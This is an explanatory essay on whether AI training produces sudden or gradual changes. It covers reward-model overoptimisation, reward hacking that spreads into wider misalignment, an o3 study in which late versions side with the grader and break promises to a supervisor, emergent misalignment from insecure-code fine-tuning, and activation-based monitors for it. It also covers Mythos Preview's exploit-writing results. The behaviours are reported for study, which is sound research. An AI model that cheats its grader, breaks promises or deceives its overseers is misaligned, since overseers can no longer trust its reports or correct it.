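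Detectors that compared a new agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller agent were not reliable either. A detector's score was how often it rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

### A true score that rises and falls smoothly

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, a proxy that language model developers use in practice. A reward model is a network that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers and then scores new answers in their place. Because human comparisons are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language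 model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

Their horizontal axis is how far the language model's behaviour has moved from its starting point. If $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after optimisation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

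Suppose there are only two possible answers and the original model gives each half the time. If optimisation raises the first to 70%, KL is 0.08 and $d$ is 0.29. If it raises the first to 90%, KL is 0.37 and $d$ is 0.61. The second shift is twice as large as the first. $d$ also roughly doubles, but KL more than quadruples, so the square root is the more natural distance.

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With the gold score set to zero at the start, they found

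$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial benefit of following the proxy, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that benefit runs out. Both differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

The next table uses the first formula with illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. For best-of-$n$ sampling, KL is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

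| Answers sampled | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Each extra unit of distance adds less to the gold score than the one before, and beyond $d = 2$ extra distance lowers the score. The slope of the curve is 1 at the start, 0 at $d = 2$ and −0.5 at $d = 3$. In the terms used for two losses, the alignment between the proxy and the gold score falls gradually through zero.

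The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers. It still held when they tested it on samples of up to 60,000, so they had predicted the decline before measuring it. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, which let them predict the peak score for other sizes. In reinforcement learning without a penalty on distance, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The curve is therefore about as smooth against training time as it is against distance.

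The smoothness has limits. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right there. Proxies of every size also did little better than chance until they were trained on about 2,000 comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study identified no explicit law for the amount of data. And because the gold standard was a reward model, real human judgements might diverge from the proxy less smoothly.

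The curve seems to hold beyond the original set-up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgements as the true score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for a smooth rise and fall than for a logarithm in particular.

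### Why one falls suddenly and the other drifts

The highway agent has two distinct strategies, merging and stopping. A compromise would probably score worse on the proxy than either, because a car that merges very slowly holds up the traffic behind it. When an agent switches strategy, the true reward jumps to a different level.

A language model's answers can change in thousands of small ways, such as becoming slightly longer or more confident. Optimisation first strengthens the features that both the proxy and the gold standard reward, then increasingly those that only the proxy rewards. The gold score also averages over a wide range of prompts, which smooths it in the same way that averaging over varied text smooths a loss.

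Noise explains part of the decline in value. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing an answer whose proxy score is two units above the mean then gains only one unit of true reward on average, because the other unit is noise. The proxy overstates the gain, but the true reward would still rise with it. The eventual fall means that optimisation also reached answers where the proxy was systematically wrong.

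Another difference between the two studies is that the sudden falls appeared between networks of different sizes, while the smooth curves mostly follow one language model as it moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues tried only two language model sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, but two sizes are too few to rule out a threshold elsewhere. The difference in strategies is probably the main reason one result is sudden and the other smooth, though the comparison cannot prove it.

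### When a model learns to cheat

A switch between strategies can also happen within a single training run. The policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) may use a cheating strategy with some small probability, which training then raises. Let that probability be $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and suppose cheating earns $\Delta$ more proxy reward than honest work. Gradient ascent on the expected proxy reward gives

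$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \Delta\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = \Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

With $\Delta = 1$, cheating takes 95 units of time to grow from 1% to 10%, then 27 to grow from 10% to 90%. If it starts at 0.1%, it takes about 1,000 units to reach 10%, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 27. Rare strategies spread slowly at first because training can only reinforce what the system tries.

The expected proxy reward is a constant plus $\Delta p$, so it rises exactly when the true reward falls. Someone watching the training reward would see a sudden improvement. Statement 3 (that a second loss would not jump if training targeted it directly) is more accurate here than in most earlier cases. If developers could train on the true reward, training would discourage cheating from the start, reducing its probability from 1% towards zero. Direct training could still produce sudden gains when the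 system found a better strategy, but it would tend to reverse a sudden loss.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, reported a change of this kind. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model in coding environments from the company's real training, where cheating could earn reward. Once the model learned to cheat, measures of misaligned behaviour also rose sharply, although training had not targeted that behaviour. These measures are the second loss here, and the jump is plotted against training steps within a run. The optimised objective changed too, because training rewarded the cheating. Monitoring for cheating could therefore have given some warning of the wider problem.

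The wider misalignment depends partly on whether the model learns to treat the cheating as a violation. Developers can tell a model during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable in that setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. The reward is unchanged, but the rewarded behaviour no longer conflicts with the instructions. This can reduce the misalignment but does not always prevent it. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, report some of the same effect outside a company's production training. They also released their saved models, so other researchers can check how abrupt the change was.

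### Siding with the grader

A model can also learn to predict what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers. Ordinary tests would show no change in the second loss, however strong this habit became.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and another authority, such as users or the company's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies use the first style, the measure is

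$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The method sets two authorities against each other because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing. The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the right authority in most cases. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

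They then applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose from the early versions to the late ones. The rise was nearly steady on two of the four tests the researchers examined most closely, and smaller and less certain on the other two. When two other authorities conflicted, such as users and the company's leadership, the model's tendency to side with one over the other changed comparatively little.

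The difference was larger for honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

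The gap grew about fivefold in percentage points and slightly more in log-odds, so the choice of scale does not explain the growth. But the honesty comparison covers only an early and a late version, so it cannot show whether the change was gradual. The coding results are better evidence of a gradual rise during training, though they cover only four versions and a jump could still have occurred between two of them.

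The late version's behaviour also changes abruptly depending on what the model has learned about its grader. Its promise-breaking rate depends on which set of documents it read, with almost no further reinforcement of either behaviour. A disposition can therefore build up gradually in training and appear suddenly when the grader's preferences differ from the developers'.

Explicit training on cheating increased this tendency in other models. On one coding-style test, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. These are before-and-after comparisons, so they don't show how the gap changed during training.

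Reinforcement learning does not always produce the effect seen in o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with saved versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The amount of training, the tasks or the details of the invented documents could explain the difference.

### Which habits training favours

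If siding with the grader spreads in some runs but not in others, developers need to know why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Such pressures could produce either a gradual rise or a jump in the trait over the course of training.

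One such pressure may be the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. To see why this is plausible, suppose a run has 1,000 updates spread evenly across its environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets about 100 chances to be reinforced if there are 10 environments, but only two if there are 500. A habit of working out what the grader rewards could be reinforced by all 1,000 updates in both cases.

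The toy model also suggests that a sharp change might appear as training tasks become more varied. Reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. The boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when starting probability and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales. If the slope were −1, reward-seeking that started out ten times rarer would need ten times as much variety to dominate. A developer who gradually made training more varied from one model to the next could cross this boundary and get a model with a different dominant strategy, even if reward-seeking grew smoothly within each run.

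## Fine-tuning on a narrow task

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model on a small set of new examples. The optimised loss is then measured on those examples, while the other losses cover everything else the model could already do and how it treats its users. These other losses usually start low, so a jump in one of them tends to be a sudden deterioration.

### Flat basins and steep edges

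Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved a model's parameters along a straight line and tested the model at points along it for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety (how it handles harmful requests). They chose the line's direction at random, to do as much damage as possible, or to follow real fine-tuning.

On a random line, each parameter shifts by its own random amount, and the scale of the shift is the standard deviation of those amounts. These are the coding scores for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters:

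| Scale of the random shift | Coding score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.002 | 86% |
| 0.003 | 80% |
| 0.004 | 74% |
| 0.005 | 45% |
| 0.0055 | 11% |
| 0.006 | 0% |

The score hardly changes at first, then slips a little, and then collapses. Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin. Larger models have wider basins. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, barely has one, and the 32-billion-parameter model's basin is nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's.

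The researchers could not test every direction, so they sampled random ones and calculated a lower limit on the share that leave the safety score unchanged. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report with 99% confidence that this share is more than 90% at a scale of 0.01. That scale is hard to reconcile with their raw results, in which the safety score stays constant only up to 0.001 and the coding score reaches zero by 0.006. The evidence that a flat region exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact width.

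They used optimisation to find the most damaging line, the direction that raises the loss most. Every score had already collapsed at the first point they tested, so the plot shows a sharp drop but not its exact shape.

A small fine-tuning update can move a model further in a harmful direction than a much larger random shift, which makes the contrast less surprising. A random shift of scale 0.003 in 7 billion parameters has a total length of $0.003\sqrt{7\times10^9}$, or about 251. But it is spread over so many dimensions that it typically moves the model only about 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance. One of the researchers' runs on harmful data moved the parameters a total of 0.071. If all that movement was in a single harmful direction, the run went about 24 times as far in that direction as the random shift typically would, even though its total length was about 3,500 times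 smaller.

Real fine-tuning falls between the two extremes. The line from Qwen2.5-7B to an official fine-tuned version looked much like a random one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, gave a narrower and sharper basin. In the direction of training on harmful data, safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities remained intact. These plots show how the model behaves along each direction, not how it changed during training. They can extend far beyond where training stopped, since one Alpaca run moved the parameters a distance of only 3.1.

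Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let $\bar S$ be the model's score averaged over random shifts of scale $\sigma$. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by a distance $d$, then

$$|\Delta \bar S| \le \frac{d}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}$$

With $\sigma = 0.003$, moving a distance of 0.001 can change the averaged score by at most 13 percentage points. Beyond a distance of about 0.01, the limit is too loose to be useful, and every measured run moved further than that.

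### Whether the edge comes from scoring

All these scores count each answer as a success or a failure, which can make a gradual change look abrupt. When the researchers instead used a measure based on the probability of the text, the curve for Qwen2.5-7B was smooth. In a much smaller model that they trained themselves, the curve for this kind of measure still steepened a great deal. The loss on web text rose by 0.08 as the scale of the shift went from 0 to 0.01, and by 1.46 as it went from 0.025 to 0.03.

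The researchers reply that thresholds do not explain everything. When asked for help with hacking, randomly shifted versions of the model inside the basin refused in different words each time. If thresholds were the whole explanation, the answers should have stayed the same until some token's probability crossed a threshold. This reasonably answers the simplest version of the objection. But the safety score counts every refusal as a full success, so it still would not show a gradual weakening of the model's tendency to refuse.

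### Bad code and bad conduct

The best-known side effect of narrow fine-tuning is emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues coined the term in 2025 after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws, and the model then gave malicious advice and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), this did not happen to models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts framed as educational. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the change.

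One explanation is that gradient descent finds general bad conduct more easily than bad conduct confined to one subject. *Follow the Gradient* reports a 2026 finding that the general solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss than the narrow one. If so, gradient descent on the narrow task would tend to change the model's conduct elsewhere, even though nobody intended it. Misconduct learned from reward can spread in a similar way.

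Chen and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They found that Qwen2.5-7B's safety basin was much narrower in the direction given by insecure code than in the direction given by secure code, while its basins for general knowledge were similar. This is consistent with a model staying capable while its behaviour gets worse. However, their safety test uses harmful requests, and emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to harmless ones. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect on harmless questions but saw no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests. The basin measurements may therefore reflect a related weakness more than emergent misalignment itself.

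### Two kinds of order parameter

In physics, an order parameter is a quantity that differs between two phases, as density does between water and ice. Researchers have looked for similar quantities that would show when a model becomes misaligned. Some are computed from the model's parameters and others from its answers.

Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) measured the parameters. They used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights $W$ and trains a small correction, called an adapter:

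$$W' = W + UV$$

$U$ and $V$ are much smaller than $W$. In the simplest case $U$ is a single column and $V$ a single row, so the adapter can only push the layer's output along one direction. To find when training settles on that direction, let $v_t$ be one of these vectors at step $t$ and compare its movement before and after that step:

$$c_t = \cos(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t)$$

The value is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and 1 if it reverses direction. Turner and colleagues found a sharp turn and concluded that the model learns the relevant direction in a narrow window of steps.

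Arnold and Lörch (2025) use plain-English questions about the model's answers as order parameters, such as whether an answer is aligned with human values or how wordy it is. Another language model judges each answer on these questions. They then estimate how much of the total statistical change in the answers each property accounts for. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the change and deteriorated last, after style and persona.

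Arnold and Lörch also found that behaviour changed well after the gradient norm, the length of the gradient, had peaked. In ordinary gradient descent, the optimised loss falls fastest at that peak. The peak could therefore serve as an early warning, but anyone who used it to date the change in behaviour would place the change too early.

Rao and colleagues tested these internal signs on a 14-billion-parameter model that they trained alternately on bad and good financial advice. The cosine measure spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model's behaviour was improving or worsening. The gradient norm had no clear peak either, apart from one spike that the researchers consider spurious. The test covered only one model and one main dataset, but the result counts against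 using either signal as a general alarm.

The model also seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice and then to resist further training on bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and training on bad advice could misalign the model again.

The usual behavioural measure can exaggerate a jump too. A judge gives each answer an alignment score from 0 to 100, and researchers count the coherent answers that score below 30. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. As the average falls in equal steps from 75 to 60, 45 and 30, the share below 30 rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16% and 50%. Real scores may instead fall into a good group and a bad group, and then the share below 30 would be more informative than the average.

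### Late, early and gradual changes

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how common emergent misalignment is and when it starts. They compared the results of training each model on secure and insecure code, to separate emergent misalignment from damage that any fine-tuning might do. They reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

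In the seven runs of open models that showed the effect, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task (range 75% to 100%) before its conduct measurably worsened. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap in alignment stayed near zero for the first 8 of 40 steps and then widened sharply. As in grokking, the second loss changed most when the optimised loss had little further to fall, although here the second loss got worse. But the researchers counted the decline as starting only once it was statistically significant, so they could have mistaken a slow early decline for a plateau.

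Early stopping is useful because the misalignment appears late. In five of the seven runs, a version of the model saved earlier in training had at least 90% of the coding skill and no measurable misalignment. The researchers could not choose among saved versions of GPT-4o, but smaller training steps removed 76.5% of its misalignment and kept 97.7% of its task performance.

Training on reckless medical advice, by contrast, misaligned all 12 models, and the misalignment began after only about 39% of the task progress. The test of conduct contains many questions about harm and safety, so training on dangerous medical advice worsens the results almost directly. In the chain-rule relation, the two gradients are probably far from perpendicular from the start. Stopping early could not prevent the misalignment without giving up much of the task progress.

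Larger models were more vulnerable to emergent misalignment, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity for code and 0.90 for medical advice. This is compatible with the finding that larger models have wider basins, because a basin can be wide in random directions but narrow in the direction in which training moves. The basin study also covered only models up to 32 billion parameters, well below the sizes at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from code.

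The clearest evidence for gradual change comes from Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned several models on insecure code and on bad advice about money, medicine and cars, among other subjects. In most cases misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss fell. If $g$ is the amount of misalignment and $f$ the training loss, this means roughly

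$$g = a - c\ln f, \qquad \frac{dg}{df} = -\frac{c}{f}$$

Each halving of the training loss then adds the same amount of misalignment. The curve of $g$ against $f$ steepens as $f$ approaches zero, but $g$ need not jump over time. If $f$ shrinks by a constant percentage per step, $g$ rises by a constant amount per step. But the comparison used the final loss of each run, so it could have missed a brief jump within a run.

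Zhang and colleagues also tried different schedules for the size of the training steps, hoping to find a narrower solution. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better conduct than the other. The largest advantage was about 17 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but only 2 to 5 points with more than 200. The schedule therefore made little difference, and much of the apparent variation came from using too few questions. The same problem affects claims about timing, because much of the early work used only eight questions.

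### Watching for the change

Running a long behavioural test at every step would show when misalignment appears, but it takes a lot of compute. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried a method that needs less. Before fine-tuning, they found seven directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its activity had drifted along each direction. They used the drift to predict the share of misaligned answers, and raised an alarm if the prediction was above 6%.

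On training datasets not used to build it, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the behavioural change or at the same check, so an alarm does not guarantee advance warning.

The total amount of drift was not enough to identify a dangerous model. Two fine-tuned versions of a Llama model had drifted about equally far along the main axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The full set of seven measurements distinguished them. Nghiem and colleagues caution that changing the model or the training method may require recalibration. The result is still better evidence for a usable warning than a spike in the gradient norm.

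A model may show the bad habit it is learning before its broader behaviour changes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that scores on a test for insecure code rose above their starting level slightly before scores on tests of broader behaviour did. This early sign could help a developer who doesn't know that the training data are bad, but it is of little use to one who does.

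### A skill that collapsed in twenty updates

Training on ordinary, harmless data can also destroy an ability abruptly. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) describes a model that learned to search for arithmetic expressions from 579 worked examples, seeing each about eight times. It solved 61.7% of the test problems. Sheikh then trained it on unrelated puzzles whose answers included no reasoning. Its score on the arithmetic problems fell to 45.1% after two updates and 3.1% after twenty. When the model was allowed more text, its score still fell from 81.5% to 11.7%.

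The optimised loss jumped as well. After the first update, the loss on the next batch of puzzles rose from 11.8 to 26.9. In a model that had seen each arithmetic example only about once, the loss fell from 10.4 to 7.7 on the same batches. The first step was probably too large, because steps a third the size produced a smaller rise. This part of the work was exploratory, and it is not a clean example of one loss being optimised smoothly while another jumps.

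Sheikh's main experiments, on competition mathematics, come closer. Three copies of a 9-billion-parameter model trained on its own correct solutions and ended with almost the same accuracy. Each then had twenty updates on either everyday instructions or the puzzles:

| Training on mathematics | Before the new task | After instructions | After puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few solutions, each seen about eight times | 95.4% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
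| Many solutions, each seen once | 94.6% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Few problems, with a new solution each time | 94.6% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

From the second update on, all three models learned the instructions about equally well, with losses within 4% of one another. The optimised loss therefore gave almost no sign that one model was losing over a third of its mathematical accuracy, and the score before the new task gave none. The third model saw the same few problems without becoming fragile, so the fragility came from repeating the same texts.

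The adapter's structure may explain part of this. Suppose the correction is a product $uv$. If both factors are 1 and a training step adds 0.1 to each, the product grows by 0.21. If $u$ is 2, the same step increases the product by 0.31. Repetition had roughly doubled the size of the $U$ factors, and later updates moved the model's weights about 1.6 times as far. Merging the adapter into the weights and starting a new one protected the model during a gentler round of training on instructions. In the harsher test above, the merged model still lost 9.4 points more than the model that had seen each solution once. Sheikh says this explanation fits the measurements but has not been shown to be the cause. The size of the collapse also varied almost fivefold between sets of repeated solutions, and nothing measured beforehand predicted it.

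The damaged model still had most of its skill. When Sheikh trained it on mathematical reasoning, one update raised its accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five raised it to 93.9%. The 25-point rise in a single update is a difficulty for statement 3. Training on the format of reasoning, with almost no mathematics, worked about as well after twenty updates. Mixing in a small share of the original solutions during the new task was a better way to keep accuracy steady, and reduced the loss of accuracy by 89% with the instructions and 46% with the puzzles.

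## Progress across a whole field: the 1919 Atlantic flight and AI hacking in 2026

Christiano expects the AI field as a whole to progress smoothly, so sudden changes inside a single training run do not contradict his forecast. Two tests of that forecast are the history of technology and the recent progress of AI systems at hacking.

### Sixteen hours across the Atlantic

For about eighty years, passenger liners held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing and gradually improved it. *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833* gives times of eight or nine days by the 1860s and four and a half days for the Mauretania in 1907. Then, in June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified bomber. They took about 16 hours and averaged 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger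 travel* (2019) puts the flight 351 years ahead of the earlier trend.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that a plane's speed could not affect the record until the plane could fly the 1,600 or so miles across the ocean. Aircraft had not suddenly become fast. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Even this overstates the Flyer's lead, because it compares a momentary top speed with an average over thousands of miles.

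Over the next 16 years, aircraft gained speed much faster than ships did. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found only one jump of more than ten years in the airspeed record between 1903 and 1976, and that came in 1956. The Atlantic record $R$ jumped anyway, because it depended on range as well as speed:

$$R = \begin{cases} v_{\text{ship}} & \text{if range} < 1{,}600 \text{ miles} \\ \max(v_{\text{ship}},\, v_{\text{plane}}) & \text{if range} \ge 1{,}600 \text{ miles} \end{cases}$$

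The jump is bigger the later aircraft gain enough range to cross the ocean, because their speed keeps rising in the meantime. Suppose aircraft speed rose evenly from 26 knots in 1903 to 106 in 1919. The liner record had been rising by 0.22 knots a year and stood at 26 knots from 1909. An aircraft with enough range in 1911 would have crossed at 66 knots, about 180 years ahead of the liner trend. A first crossing in 1919 would be roughly twice as many years ahead. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, another crew crossed in several stages. Their longest flight covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole trip took more than ten days, so a liner would have been quicker.

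The 1919 flight counts against a strong version of statement 3 (that a loss would not jump if people optimised it directly). Someone who cared only about crossing quickly would still have had to wait for an aircraft with enough range, and then a much faster crossing would suddenly have become possible. People were also trying to make the crossing, since the Daily Mail had offered a large cash prize for it, which was suspended during the war. More effort on range might have produced a slower aircraft that could cross at an earlier date, which could have made the jump smaller without removing it.

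AI Impacts sees weak evidence that jumps are more common in measures people neglect. The Atlantic speed record improved incrementally while liner companies competed for it, and jumped more often in the later age of flight, when it seems to have mattered less. The 1919 flight fits this pattern badly because there was a prize for it.

Christiano's forecast is about usefulness, though, and the flight did little for Atlantic travel at the time. The Mauretania could carry 2,300 passengers, while the bomber carried two men. The bomber's number of people multiplied by its speed was less than half a percent of the liner's, so by that measure there was no jump in 1919.

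### How often technologies jump

The Atlantic record is one of 37 technological trends (38 by another count) that AI Impacts examined to see how common jumps are. It found ten events that each put at least one trend clearly more than a century ahead of its earlier rate of progress. These include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons. Another five events each put at least one trend clearly between ten and a hundred years ahead. On average, jumps of more than a century accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

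Thirty-two percent of the trends had at least one clear jump of more than a century, but this figure is probably too high for technology in general. The researchers picked cases that looked likely to contain jumps, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered bounties. AI Impacts therefore treats the results as a loose upper bound. Four of the ten biggest events also come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic. However, the researchers could have missed some jumps because they examined some trends over fairly short periods.

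The Great Eastern, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. Grace notes that the hyperbola fits the earlier warship data better, although it predicted ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s.

Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image-recognition errors, jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress. The image-recognition trend is weak evidence because it covers only a couple of years of earlier progress.

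Sorting the survey's trends by what they measure gives Christiano some support. Trends in features that are desirable but not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. The six trends that measured something close to a product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a machine can clean, had only two jumps in total, neither of more than 100 years.

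The Paris Gun shows why a feature might jump. In 1918 this German weapon fired shells 25 miles up, and the previous known record was about one mile. Its designers wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and the altitude was a by-product. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building.

However, this difference between features and main purposes could come from how the cases were chosen. People may notice jumps in features more easily and suggest them more often, and features are easier to measure. One of Grace's open questions is whether trends jump less when people put more effort into improving them directly. This is close to what Christiano needs to know.

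### Thresholds that people pay to cross

In theory, value should also change more smoothly than technical performance. AI Impacts imagines that a gun becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. If current guns reach 100 metres per second, manufacturers will spend heavily to reach 500, up to the point where the new gun costs nearly a hundred times as much. Bullet speed then jumps, but the buyer pays much more for the much better gun.

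Suppose the old gun is worth 1 unit more than it costs, and the new one is worth 100 units but initially costs 98. The large jump in what the gun can do then raises the buyer's gain only from 1 to 2. If manufacturing gets cheaper year by year, the gain grows gradually from there.

AI Impacts describes this as a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons fit it to some extent, because they were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight but not clearly ahead in cost-effectiveness. The survey's three measures of overall value had no jumps, though three is very few and these trends were especially hard to measure.

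The argument has two limits that matter for hacking. It depends on someone seeing the threshold in advance and paying to reach it, so if an ability arrives as a by-product of other work, there may be no extra cost to offset the gain. The cost also falls on the buyer, which doesn't help the person being shot at.

### Hacking as a by-product

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and released it only to a group of partners because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for this, and attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. On this account, hacking performance is a second loss. But this is the developer's own description, and Anthropic could have used coding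 exercises that teach many of the same skills without "explicitly" training the model to hack.

On some measures, Mythos Preview was far better than Anthropic's earlier models. Given flaws already found in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

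Another test covered about 7,000 places where outside data enters open-source programs and graded the damage on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Opus 4.6 never reached the most severe level, complete control of the program, while Mythos Preview reached it ten times. The difference between the models therefore looks like a doubling or like a new ability, depending on how much damage counts as a success.

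General ability also rose sharply on some tests, so it did not simply improve steadily while hacking leapt. Anthropic's official description of the model (2026) reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Adaptive Security's *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, rose from 80.8% with Opus 4.6 to 93.9%, and the score on the 2026 US mathematics olympiad rose from 42.3% to 97.6%. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, argues that the model did not break the trend once its larger size and the time elapsed are taken into account, but that developers' renewed ability to increase size was itself effectively a break.

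Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Neither lead would count as a jump by AI Impacts' ten-year standard. But the trend covered only about fifteen months, so Mythos Preview's lead was nearly half as long as the trend itself. The Atlantic flight's lead was four and a half times as long as the liner record, which began in 1841.

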